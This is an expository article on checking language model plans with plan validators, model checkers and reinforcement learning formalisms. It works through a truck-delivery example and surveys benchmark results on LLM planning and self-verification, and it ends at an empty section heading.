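# Using Planners, Model Checkers and Reinforcement Learning Systems to Verify Language Model Outputs

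## What it means to verify a language model's output

A language model generates text by continuing it plausibly, which doesn't guarantee that a plan, action or program in the text is correct. Verifying such an output means using a separate program to check it against a formal definition of correctness. Most programs that can do this come from older parts of computer science. Planners search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Model checkers test whether designs follow rules about the order and timing of events. Reinforcement learning systems estimate how well a way of acting will turn out.

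A *candidate* is a language model output that has not yet been checked. A *verifier* is a component outside the model that accepts, rejects or scores the candidate, and its answer is the *verdict*. Many verifiers also return *feedback*, which is any information beyond the verdict, such as the number of the step that failed. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback that ranges from a bare yes or no to a suggested alternative. The verifier checks the candidate against a *specification*, a formal statement of actions, goals and rules. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed dividing planning between a language model that guesses plans and external "critics" that vet them.

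Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, write a verifier as a function v(x, y) → {0, 1}, where x is the specification, y the candidate, and 1 means "accept". Two properties matter:

- The verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the specification: v(x, y) = 1 implies that y meets x.
- The verifier is *complete* if it never rejects a candidate that meets the specification: y meets x implies that v(x, y) = 1.

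Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Useful tools are often sound and mostly complete. Wilf and colleagues note that Verus, which checks programs in the Rust language against formal specifications, is sound but not complete. It therefore rejects some correct programs.

Soundness covers every possible candidate, including one designed to fool the verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies this worst-case standard to verifiers that use random tests. The "soundness error" bounds the chance of accepting a false claim, even when the party making the claim chooses its strategy adversarially. A low false acceptance rate (the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts) on a sample of ordinary outputs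 is a weaker property.

"Complete" means something different for a planner than for a verifier. A *complete planner* finds a plan whenever one exists, while a complete verifier only accepts every good plan it is given. A language model paired with a perfect verifier can therefore still fail on a solvable task, because the model may never propose a plan that works. Gundawar and colleagues say that in their own system, soundness comes from the critics and completeness depends on the generator. A model and verifier also can't establish that a task has no solution, which a complete planner can do if its search runs out of possibilities.

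(A third usage is in circulation. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls a check a "completeness verifier" if it establishes that the system proposed *every* right answer. Its example is a problem with the answers 0 and 2. A system proposes only 2, substitution confirms that 2 works, and the missing 0 never comes before the verifier at all.)

### A truck and two packages

A small delivery task illustrates these definitions. A truck that can hold one package starts at a depot, D. Two-way roads join D to A and A to B. Package p1 must go from A to D, and package p2 from B to A. The truck can drive along a road, load a package and unload it.

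Suppose a language model proposes this plan: drive to A, load p1, drive to B, load p2, drive to A, unload p2, drive to D, unload p1. The fourth step is impossible because the truck is already full when it reaches B, though the plan looks efficient and seems to deliver both packages. Moving "load p1" from second place to sixth repairs the plan: drive to A, drive to B, load p2, drive to A, unload p2, load p1, drive to D, unload p1.

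### The truck as a planning task

Researchers built planners to find a course of action from a description of the world, so that programmers wouldn't have to write a new procedure for each problem. STRIPS, developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, was an early formalism for such descriptions. It shaped the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which people now use to describe actions, starting states and goals to a planner (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*).

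A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment; any fact not in the set is false. The truck's starting state is

s₀ = {at(truck, D), at(p1, A), at(p2, B), empty},

plus the road facts, which never change. The *goal* is a condition on the final state: at(p1, D) and at(p2, A). Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *effects*, which it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
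|---|---|---|---|
| drive(x, y) | at(truck, x), road(x, y) | at(truck, y) | at(truck, x) |
| load(p, x) | at(truck, x), at(p, x), empty | in(p) | at(p, x), empty |
| unload(p, x) | at(truck, x), in(p) | at(p, x), empty | in(p) |

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give the general definition in symbols. Write Pre⁺(a) and Pre⁻(a) for the facts that action a requires to be true and false, and Eff⁺(a) and Eff⁻(a) for the facts it makes true and false. Then a is applicable in state s if Pre⁺(a) ⊆ s and Pre⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅, and the next state is

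succ(s, a) = (s \ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a).

If a is not applicable in s, succ(s, a) is undefined. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, and it solves the task if every action is applicable in the state where it is executed and the last state satisfies the goal. A plan validator checks this by executing the plan on the description. On the faulty candidate, it stops at step four because load(p2, B) requires the fact "empty", which load(p1, A) has removed.

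That verdict depends on one word in the table. Without "empty" in the preconditions of load, the faulty candidate would be a valid plan, and a sound validator would be right to accept it, because soundness only requires the verdict to be correct for the specification, not for the real truck.

A validator's designer must also choose how to treat an action that is not applicable. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) lets any action occur in any state, but gives it no effect if its preconditions fail. If load(p1, D) is inserted before the correct eight steps when p1 is not at D, the nine-step sequence solves the task under Bylander's convention but not under that of Stein and colleagues. The stricter convention is usually better for an agent acting in the world, because a failed action there tends to have consequences.

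### The truck as a transition system

A model checker takes a formal model and a rule, and tests whether every possible behaviour of the model obeys the rule. Engineers built model checkers to find errors in designs such as circuits and communication protocols, where a fault may appear only when events happen in a rare order. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, name SPIN and NuSMV as examples.

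The model is a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a relation → that links each state to the states that can follow it, and a labelling of each state with the facts that hold in it. For the truck, s → s′ holds whenever some applicable action leads from s to s′. There are 45 states, because the truck has three possible positions and the two packages have fifteen possible arrangements. Each package can be at D, A, B or in the truck, but the truck can hold only one at a time.

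Rules about order require *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds in every state from now on, ◇φ means that φ holds in some state now or later, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. More precisely, φ U ψ is true on a sequence of states s₀, s₁, … if ψ holds at some sⱼ and φ holds at every sᵢ with i < j.

Now suppose that p2 is urgent, and the truck must not pick up p1 until p2 has arrived:

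¬in(p1) U at(p2, A).

The eight-step plan satisfies this rule, but a nine-step plan that delivers p1 first and then goes back for p2 breaks it at the second step. A plan validator given only the planning task still accepts the nine-step plan, because every action in it is applicable and it reaches the goal.

We can ask two questions about this model. The first is whether the sequence of states produced by a single candidate plan satisfies φ. Dantas and colleagues define a plan's safety this way, and they use the finite-trace version of temporal logic because a plan ends. On a finite sequence, "eventually p" is true only if p holds at or before the last state. The second question is whether *every* behaviour of the whole system M that starts in s₀ satisfies φ, which is written M ⊨ φ. In the truck example the answer is no, and a model checker would return a *counterexample* of two actions: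 drive to A, load p1.

### The truck as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning was developed to solve a different problem, in which an agent has to learn from the consequences of its actions, which may be delayed and partly random. Bista (2026), in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the subject as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty, delayed consequences and limited information. Nobody has to write down the preconditions and effects of each action, provided the agent can try actions and receive a numerical reward.

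The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S and A are the states and actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and it depends on nothing earlier than s. R(s, a) is the *reward*, a number the agent collects for the action. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *policy* π chooses an action in each state. Its *value function* is the expected sum of future rewards,

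V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The related function Q(s, a) gives the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards.

Suppose every action in the truck problem has a reward of −1, the process ends when both packages have arrived, and γ = 1. The best policy then has value −8 at the start, because the shortest plan has eight steps. A policy that drives back and forth forever has value −∞. After the truck first drives to A, the best policy's Q-values are −7 for driving on to B and −8 for loading p1.

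The three descriptions treat loading p1 at the second step differently. It is legal in the planning task, but the temporal rule forbids it. The value function scores it one point lower than the alternative, and nothing marks it as forbidden unless the reward includes a penalty for breaking the rule. Such a score ranks actions, so anyone who wants a verdict must still choose a threshold.

The Markov decision process adds chance. Suppose that each attempt to drive between A and B fails one time in ten and leaves the truck where it was. The eight-step plan uses that road twice, so it succeeds without a failed attempt only 81 per cent of the time. A policy chooses each action based on the current state, so it can try the road again after a failure, and the best value falls only from −8 to about −8.2.

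### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

The truck has sixteen concrete actions (four drives, six ways to load and six to unload), so there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of eight actions. Exactly one of them solves the task. Validating that sequence takes eight steps, each of which involves looking up a few facts and changing a few. In general, the work of validating a classical plan, which is a list of actions whose effects are certain, grows in proportion to the plan's length.

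In computing, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group means looking up just 44,850 pairs.

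Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be converted to it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

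Planning with n facts is in PSPACE even though a shortest plan can be exponentially long. A shortest plan always has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer plan would visit some state twice and removing the loop would shorten it. To test whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, Bylander's algorithm tries every state as a halfway point and runs the same test on each half, with N/2 steps. It needs to store only one halfway point for each level of halving. For the truck, with its twelve changeable facts, that means about twelve states in memory at a time. The algorithm is slow, however, because it goes through all the states again and again.

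Bylander also showed how to turn any Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with polynomially bounded memory into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast method for all planning tasks would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Planning remains this hard even if each action is limited to two preconditions and two effects.

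None of this proves that finding a plan must be slow. The class P contains, roughly, the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Everything in P is also in PSPACE, and Quanta Magazine (2025) calls the relationship between the two classes one of the central questions of complexity theory. Anthropic's proof in November 2026 that two algebraic relatives of P and NP differ did not settle that question. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Still, nobody has a fast general planner, and almost nobody expects one.

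PSPACE-completeness also describes the worst case, and delivery tasks like this one are much easier. With twenty packages, the task has about 80 billion states, but the truck can deliver the packages one at a time in at most 120 actions. Bylander's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a planner will be slow on a particular task.

The saving also depends on what the verifier has to confirm. Validating the eight-step plan shows that it works but doesn't rule out a seven-step plan, and deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists is also PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp and colleagues point out that a plan of polynomial length can be verified in polynomial time, but some tasks may have only exponentially long plans. This is less of a worry with a language model, because the model has to write the plan out before anyone can check it.

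Plans that contain loops are harder to check. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that evaluating a looping plan in a deterministic domain is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether such a plan exists. A short plan with a loop can run for an exponentially long time, so its length does not limit the work of checking it. Programs and agent workflows that repeat a step until it is done can be hard to check for the same reason.

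## Deciding whether an outside verifier is needed

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, so they need a separate program to check their plans. An algorithm can check a plan much more easily than it can find one. In their view, however, a language model doesn't run an algorithm for either task but retrieves text resembling the plans in its training data, so checking a plan may not be easier for the model than finding one.

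### The evidence in 2023 and 2024

On average, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal, though results varied a lot between domains. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks one at a time, and without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. Kambhampati and colleagues then disguised the tasks by replacing the names of actions and objects with unrelated words. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Renaming doesn't affect a planner, because the structure of the task is unchanged, so they took the drop as a sign that the models had been retrieving plans from memory.

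They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning, because it takes constant time to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the question is.

The evidence on self-checking came from graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. A program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4 100 small graphs, and it coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. When GPT-4 also criticised and revised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, the score fell to 1. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but as a verifier it never recognised one, usually because its criticism cited a connection that didn't exist. With an ordinary program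 as the verifier, the score rose to nearly 40. Sampling 15 answers and using the program to pick out a correct one worked equally well, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered little.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the experiment to other tasks, including the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The first three columns of numbers give correct answers out of 100. The last two come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates it rejects.

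| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 checking itself | GPT-4 with a sound verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld, though much less than the sound verifier did, so the 2024 claim was too sweeping even for GPT-4. A low false acceptance rate can also mislead, as the graph colouring row shows. GPT-4 accepted only 25 of the 382 wrong colourings, but it accepted just 5 of the 118 correct ones, so five out of every six colourings it approved were wrong.

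### Frontier models that can plan

The best language models can now plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report this in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The tasks are also much larger than those in earlier studies. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a common benchmark for language models, have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have 477.

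Each model received the task in PDDL and had one attempt, without tools. The plan validator VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
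| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner. On the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks in total, more than Gemini did, but the best planner for each domain could be identified only after seeing the results.

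Corrêa and colleagues also estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The planners ran on a single CPU core and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

Newer models do better still on some tasks. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models to write out complete solutions to four-by-four sliding puzzles without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 960 attempts at puzzles that need 10 to 40 moves, and all 240 at puzzles that need 50 or 60. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 56 per cent of the first set. But the strong models' solutions were often longer than necessary. Only 27 per cent of Astra's solutions in the first set were as short as possible,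 and on the longer puzzles it used an average of 71 unnecessary moves.

A model's success in one setting may not carry over to another. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in two domains, one of them Blocksworld, while the planner Fast Downward solved 20 within its five-minute limit. The researchers chose the tasks to be hard for planners. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 600 Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench with disguised names. There it solved only 6.2 per cent, while Claude 4.6 solved 60.5 per cent. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the disguised names may not fully explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse in the second.

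### What remains of the 2024 argument

Retrieval from memory is now a weak explanation for how the best models plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names. Its reasoning traces show that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks with disguised names and 141 with the original names.

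The argument from constant time per token is also weaker now, because current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the time they spend can vary by problem even if the time per token is constant. Gemini wrote more on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Corrêa and colleagues say that a language model still guarantees neither that its plans are valid nor that it will find a plan when one exists. They discarded every plan that the validator VAL rejected, so their success figures describe a language model combined with a validator, which is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues recommended.

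A perfect test record doesn't guarantee that a model will never fail. A model that fails on 0.3 per cent of tasks would still pass all of 960 independent tests about 6 per cent of the time, and an agent with that failure rate that wrote 1,000 plans a day would produce about three bad ones. Cheng and Ling's tests provide somewhat weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because they gave each model three attempts at each of 320 puzzles, and attempts at the same puzzle aren't fully independent. A low failure rate on sliding puzzles also wouldn't establish a low failure rate on other tasks.

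Language models are also bad at recognising when a task has no solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked the results against PDDL descriptions that the models couldn't see. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the systems recognised this in under 10 per cent of episodes. The best system solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step and one impossible action ended the run, none solved more than 40 per cent. These agents could have written a full plan before acting, but they mostly acted without inspecting the state. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so the strongest current models may do better.

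### Language models as verifiers

Later work has also weakened the claim that language models can't check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-criticism improves planning when the model checks the preconditions of each action in a plan. A plan validator does roughly the same thing, but the model isn't guaranteed to do it correctly.

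Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn this kind of checking from short plans and extend it to long ones if the domain is "well-formed". In a well-formed domain, every effect of an action changes the fact it names. The truck from the introduction is an example. Loading requires an empty truck and always makes it non-empty, so a verifier can track whether the truck is empty by counting. The count starts at 1 for an empty truck, falls by 1 with each load and rises by 1 with each unload. In the faulty plan, the count is already 0 when the second package is due to be loaded, so that step fails.

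Counting fails if an action can make a fact true when it is already true. After "lock, lock, unlock", a door has been locked twice and unlocked only once, but it is now unlocked. The verifier must instead find the last action that affected the door. Sarrof and colleagues show that in some domains of this kind, transformers are not expected to generalise to longer plans. Their positive theorem describes what a transformer can learn under a formal model of training, and does not certify any particular language model.

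Progress may also be uneven across the things a verifier has to judge. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger models and longer reasoning help much more with judging whether an action is possible and what it changes than with judging whether a goal can be reached at all. This fits the poor results on impossible tasks.

GPT-4's main fault as a judge of graph colourings was rejecting correct answers, but many newer verifiers are more prone to accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model verifier that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones on a mathematics benchmark. When the "answers" were just single symbols or stock opening phrases, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of them on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0 per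 cent. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine frontier models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Repeating a judgment has limits too. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small open models choose among 128 of their own answers to each problem in mathematics, code and puzzles. Let p be the probability that a model scores a given wrong answer at least as highly as a given correct one. This error splits into two parts:

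p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging many judgments reduces the variance by making the model more consistent, which pushes p towards 0 for some pairs of answers and towards 1 for others. For pairs in the second group, the model then prefers the wrong answer almost every time. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining error as computing time grows. Their best selection method was still, on average, 14.3 percentage points worse than a perfect selector.

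### When there is no formal specification

An imperfect judge may still be worth using if the alternative is no check at all. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good essay, and success at many tasks in medicine or robotics is also hard to define formally. Choosing well among several attempts can also be valuable. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark for agents, choosing perfectly among five attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 13.0 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by 20.9, according to Buvanesh and colleagues.

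Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, developed a method for such cases. A typical language model judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, and on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench this left 27 per cent of comparisons tied. Their method looks at the probability that the model assigns to every possible score and computes the average:

score = Σ p(v) φ(v),

where p(v) is the probability of choosing score v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. The method then averages over repeated judgments and over several criteria. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a finer scale raised the share of pairs in which it preferred the successful attempt from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. Combining three criteria gave 78.3 per cent.

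Selecting attempts this way produced a success rate of 86.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench V2. A perfect selector with access to every attempt on the benchmark's leaderboard would have reached 98.9 per cent. A judge that ranks pairs correctly 78 per cent of the time is useful for choosing what to try or what a person should look at first, but a poor basis for letting an agent take irreversible actions.

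Kambhampati and colleagues object that when a task has no formal standard, nobody can easily tell whether a model's criticism helped. Kwok and colleagues could measure their judge's accuracy because they knew which attempts had succeeded. Anyone using such a judge elsewhere needs a sample of cases with trustworthy answers, perhaps from experts. Separating out the parts of a task that can be formalised also helps. For example, a program can check that a travel plan stays within its budget and that its flights don't overlap, so a language model only has to judge whether the plan suits the traveller's tastes.

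### Four questions for deciding

Kambhampati asked in Communications of the ACM "who is certifying the correctness of the final answer". Whether an outside verifier should certify it depends on four questions.

1. Does a formal specification exist, or can someone write one? If so, a sound verifier is possible, though its verdict is only as good as the specification. If only some requirements can be made formal, it makes sense to check those with a program and use a language model or a person for the rest.

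2. How costly is an error? Let q be the chance that a candidate is wrong, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of a check. A sound and complete verifier is worth running if qL > c, assuming that a rejected candidate can be replaced at little cost. If q is 0.3 per cent and an error costs $10,000, checking is worth up to $30 per candidate, and validating a plan costs far less. Writing the specification is usually the larger expense, so it pays off sooner if the agent will perform many similar tasks. For a brainstorming tool whose user reads every suggestion, L may be too small to justify the work.

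3. Is checking cheaper than solving? It usually is for an ordinary plan, but it may not be if the specification demands the shortest plan or the model claims that no plan exists. Sometimes a good choice of task makes even optimality easy to check. Cheng and Ling added up how far each tile was from its destination. Since each move brings one tile at most one step closer, this sum is a minimum for the number of moves, and any solution of that length must be optimal. Without such a shortcut, the verifier may have to do as much searching as a planner.

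4. Would a planner alone do the job? Anyone who has a complete PDDL description should try a planner first, because it may solve the task in seconds and its plans are valid by construction. Seipp, one of the researchers who found that frontier models rival planners, said in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is still "rarely the best choice". He recommends having it write components for a planner instead. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, likewise argue for using language models to generate planners, which can then run with little further help from the model. A language model is more useful as the source of plans when planners run out of time, as they did on many of the tasks in *SafeGen-LLM*. The PDDL description is already there in such cases, so adding a validator costs almost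 nothing.

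## Checking plans with validators and planners

A plan validator checks whether a given plan reaches the goal and whether every step along the way is possible. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the best-known validator, which they first built to check several thousand plans for an international planning competition. A planner searches for plans, so it can also determine whether a task is impossible or whether a more efficient plan exists, which executing a single plan can't show.

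### Executing a plan step by step

A validator needs a description of the actions, a description of the particular task, and the candidate plan. In PDDL, the truck's load action looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at truck ?x) (at ?p ?x) (empty))
  :effect (and (in ?p) (not (at ?p ?x)) (not (empty))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark stand for objects, and the plan fills them in. The line `(load p2 b)` in a plan means "load package p2 at place B". The validator then works as follows:

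1. Parse the files. Reject the candidate if it names an unknown action or object, or gives an action the wrong number or type of objects.
2. Set the current state to the starting state.
3. Take the next action and look up its preconditions in the current state. If one doesn't hold, reject the candidate and report the step and the precondition.
4. Otherwise, remove the facts that the action makes false, add the facts that it makes true, and return to step 3 if any actions are left.
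5. After the last action, accept the candidate if every goal condition holds. If not, reject it and report the missing conditions.

Parsing needs some care because language models often write plans in English. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used fixed templates to convert GPT-4's sentences into PDDL actions, and counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't extract a plan from it. A more flexible converter, such as a second language model, might correct a mistake or introduce one, in which case the validator would be checking a plan that the first model didn't propose.

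The faulty truck plan from the introduction gets through three steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | truck at D, p1 at A, p2 at B, empty |
| 1 | drive(D, A) | all hold | truck at A, p1 at A, p2 at B, empty |
| 2 | load(p1, A) | all hold | truck at A, p1 in truck, p2 at B |
| 3 | drive(A, B) | all hold | truck at B, p1 in truck, p2 at B |
| 4 | load(p2, B) | "empty" doesn't hold | |

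With its default settings, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. With the option for detailed output, its report on this plan would look roughly like this:

```
Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in:
(load p2 b)
Plan Repair Advice:
(load p2 b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 4
(Set (empty) to true)
```

VAL prints a time instead of a step number because it also accepts plans in which several actions happen at once, if they don't interfere with one another. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) takes three kinds of fault from VAL's reports: unmet preconditions, unmet goal conditions and actions with illegal objects.

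### Repair advice and its limits

VAL bases its advice on the logical form of the failed precondition. If a single fact is missing, the advice is to make it true. If several facts joined by "and" are missing, the advice lists all of them. If the facts are joined by "or", the advice is to make any one of them true. For example, if the truck had to be empty *or* have a trailer to load a package, VAL would suggest making either fact true.

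The advice gives the condition that must hold at step 4 but not an action that would achieve it, and it doesn't account for the rest of the plan. In the truck example, the only way to empty the truck at B is to unload p1 there. Inserting that action lets step 4 succeed, but the last step then fails because the truck arrives at D without p1.

Howey and colleagues make some repairs automatically, for instance when only one action could bring about the missing condition. They note that in the worst case, turning advice into a repair is as hard as planning. *GAVEL* (2026) does something similar for robot plans written by a language model. If a grasp fails because the robot is too far away, the system inserts a movement. If the object is in a closed container, it inserts a movement to the container and an action that opens it. The system sends a fault back to the language model only if no such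 edit can fix it. Edits can make a plan worse, as unloading p1 at B does, so *GAVEL* keeps the best version so far and stops if an edit leads back to a plan it has already tried.

A validator can also help diagnose a fault by checking the plan against a weaker description. Valmeekam and colleagues weakened the description in two ways, by ignoring everything that actions make false and by ignoring preconditions. The faulty truck plan passes under the first weakening, because "empty" then stays true. The plan therefore contains all the actions it needs, but one of them undoes a condition for another. About 39 per cent of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans had a more basic fault, since they failed to reach the goal even with both weakenings applied.

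### Testing whether the goal is still reachable

When a plan fails partway through, the steps before the failure may still be a good start, or they may have led to a state from which the goal is unreachable. To find out which, one can run a planner from the state after the last valid step.

Most such planners search forwards from the starting state. They work out which states each applicable action leads to, then repeat this for the new states until they find one that satisfies the goal. They choose which states to try first using a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Fast Downward is a widely used system of this kind. LAMA, a planner built on it, first looks for any valid plan and then tries to improve on it.

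In the truck example, the goal is still reachable after the third step. The truck can take p1 to D, return for p2 and bring it to A, which takes eight more actions. The complete plan then has eleven steps, three more than necessary.

Now suppose the truck has fuel for only four drives, the number the correct eight-step plan uses. After the first three steps of the faulty plan, it has fuel for only two more. It still has to carry p1 along two roads and p2 along one, and it can't carry both at once, so it needs at least three drives. A planner would search every state the truck could still reach and find no solution.

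A validator would report the failure at step 4 in both versions of the task. In the version with limited fuel, though, the goal was already unreachable after step 3. Before that step, the truck could still have unloaded p1 at A and followed the correct plan. A planner can find the step that made the goal unreachable by testing whether the goal can still be reached from states along the plan. No later action can make it reachable again, so a binary search needs only about ten tests for a plan of 1,000 steps. Each test may be slow, however, particularly when the goal is unreachable.

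### Repairing a language model's plan with a planner

A planner can also use the language model's plan as a starting point for its search. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with LPG, a planner that starts from a "seed" plan and removes flaws until the plan is valid. They gave it GPT-4's plans for Blocksworld, Blocksworld with disguised names, and Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. For comparison, they also ran LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan as long as GPT-4's.

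| Domain | Search steps, empty seed | Search steps, random seed | Search steps, GPT-4 seed | Final plan length, empty seed | Final plan length, GPT-4 seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

All of the resulting plans were valid, as expected from a sound planner. Starting from GPT-4's plans instead of an empty seed reduced the average number of search steps by 44 per cent in Blocksworld and 34 per cent in Logistics. It gave no benefit when the names were disguised. The number of edits between GPT-4's plan and the final plan was about half the length of GPT-4's plan, so a good deal of the original usually remained.

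The savings are less impressive than they look. GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were already valid in 34 per cent of the tasks, leaving LPG little or nothing to repair. The step counts also leave out the computation needed to run GPT-4, which is large compared with a search of 16 steps. And the repaired plans were longer than those LPG found from scratch, by 27 per cent in Blocksworld and 36 per cent in Logistics. A seed seems more likely to help on tasks where planners run out of time, but these experiments didn't test that, and the Logistics averages leave out tasks that needed 550 search steps or more.

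Another reason to start from the model's plan is that it may reflect wishes the user expressed in words but nobody wrote into the specification, such as an order in which to visit customers. Standard LPG doesn't minimise changes to the plan, so it might discard such details, but Valmeekam and colleagues point out that other versions of LPG do.

GPT-4's plans helped people less than they helped LPG. In the same paper, 48 participants worked on a Blocksworld task with a suggestion from GPT-4, and 49 worked without one. The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, time or mental effort. Three participants judged a wrong suggestion to be correct, and two of them submitted it as their own plan.

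### Proving that no plan exists

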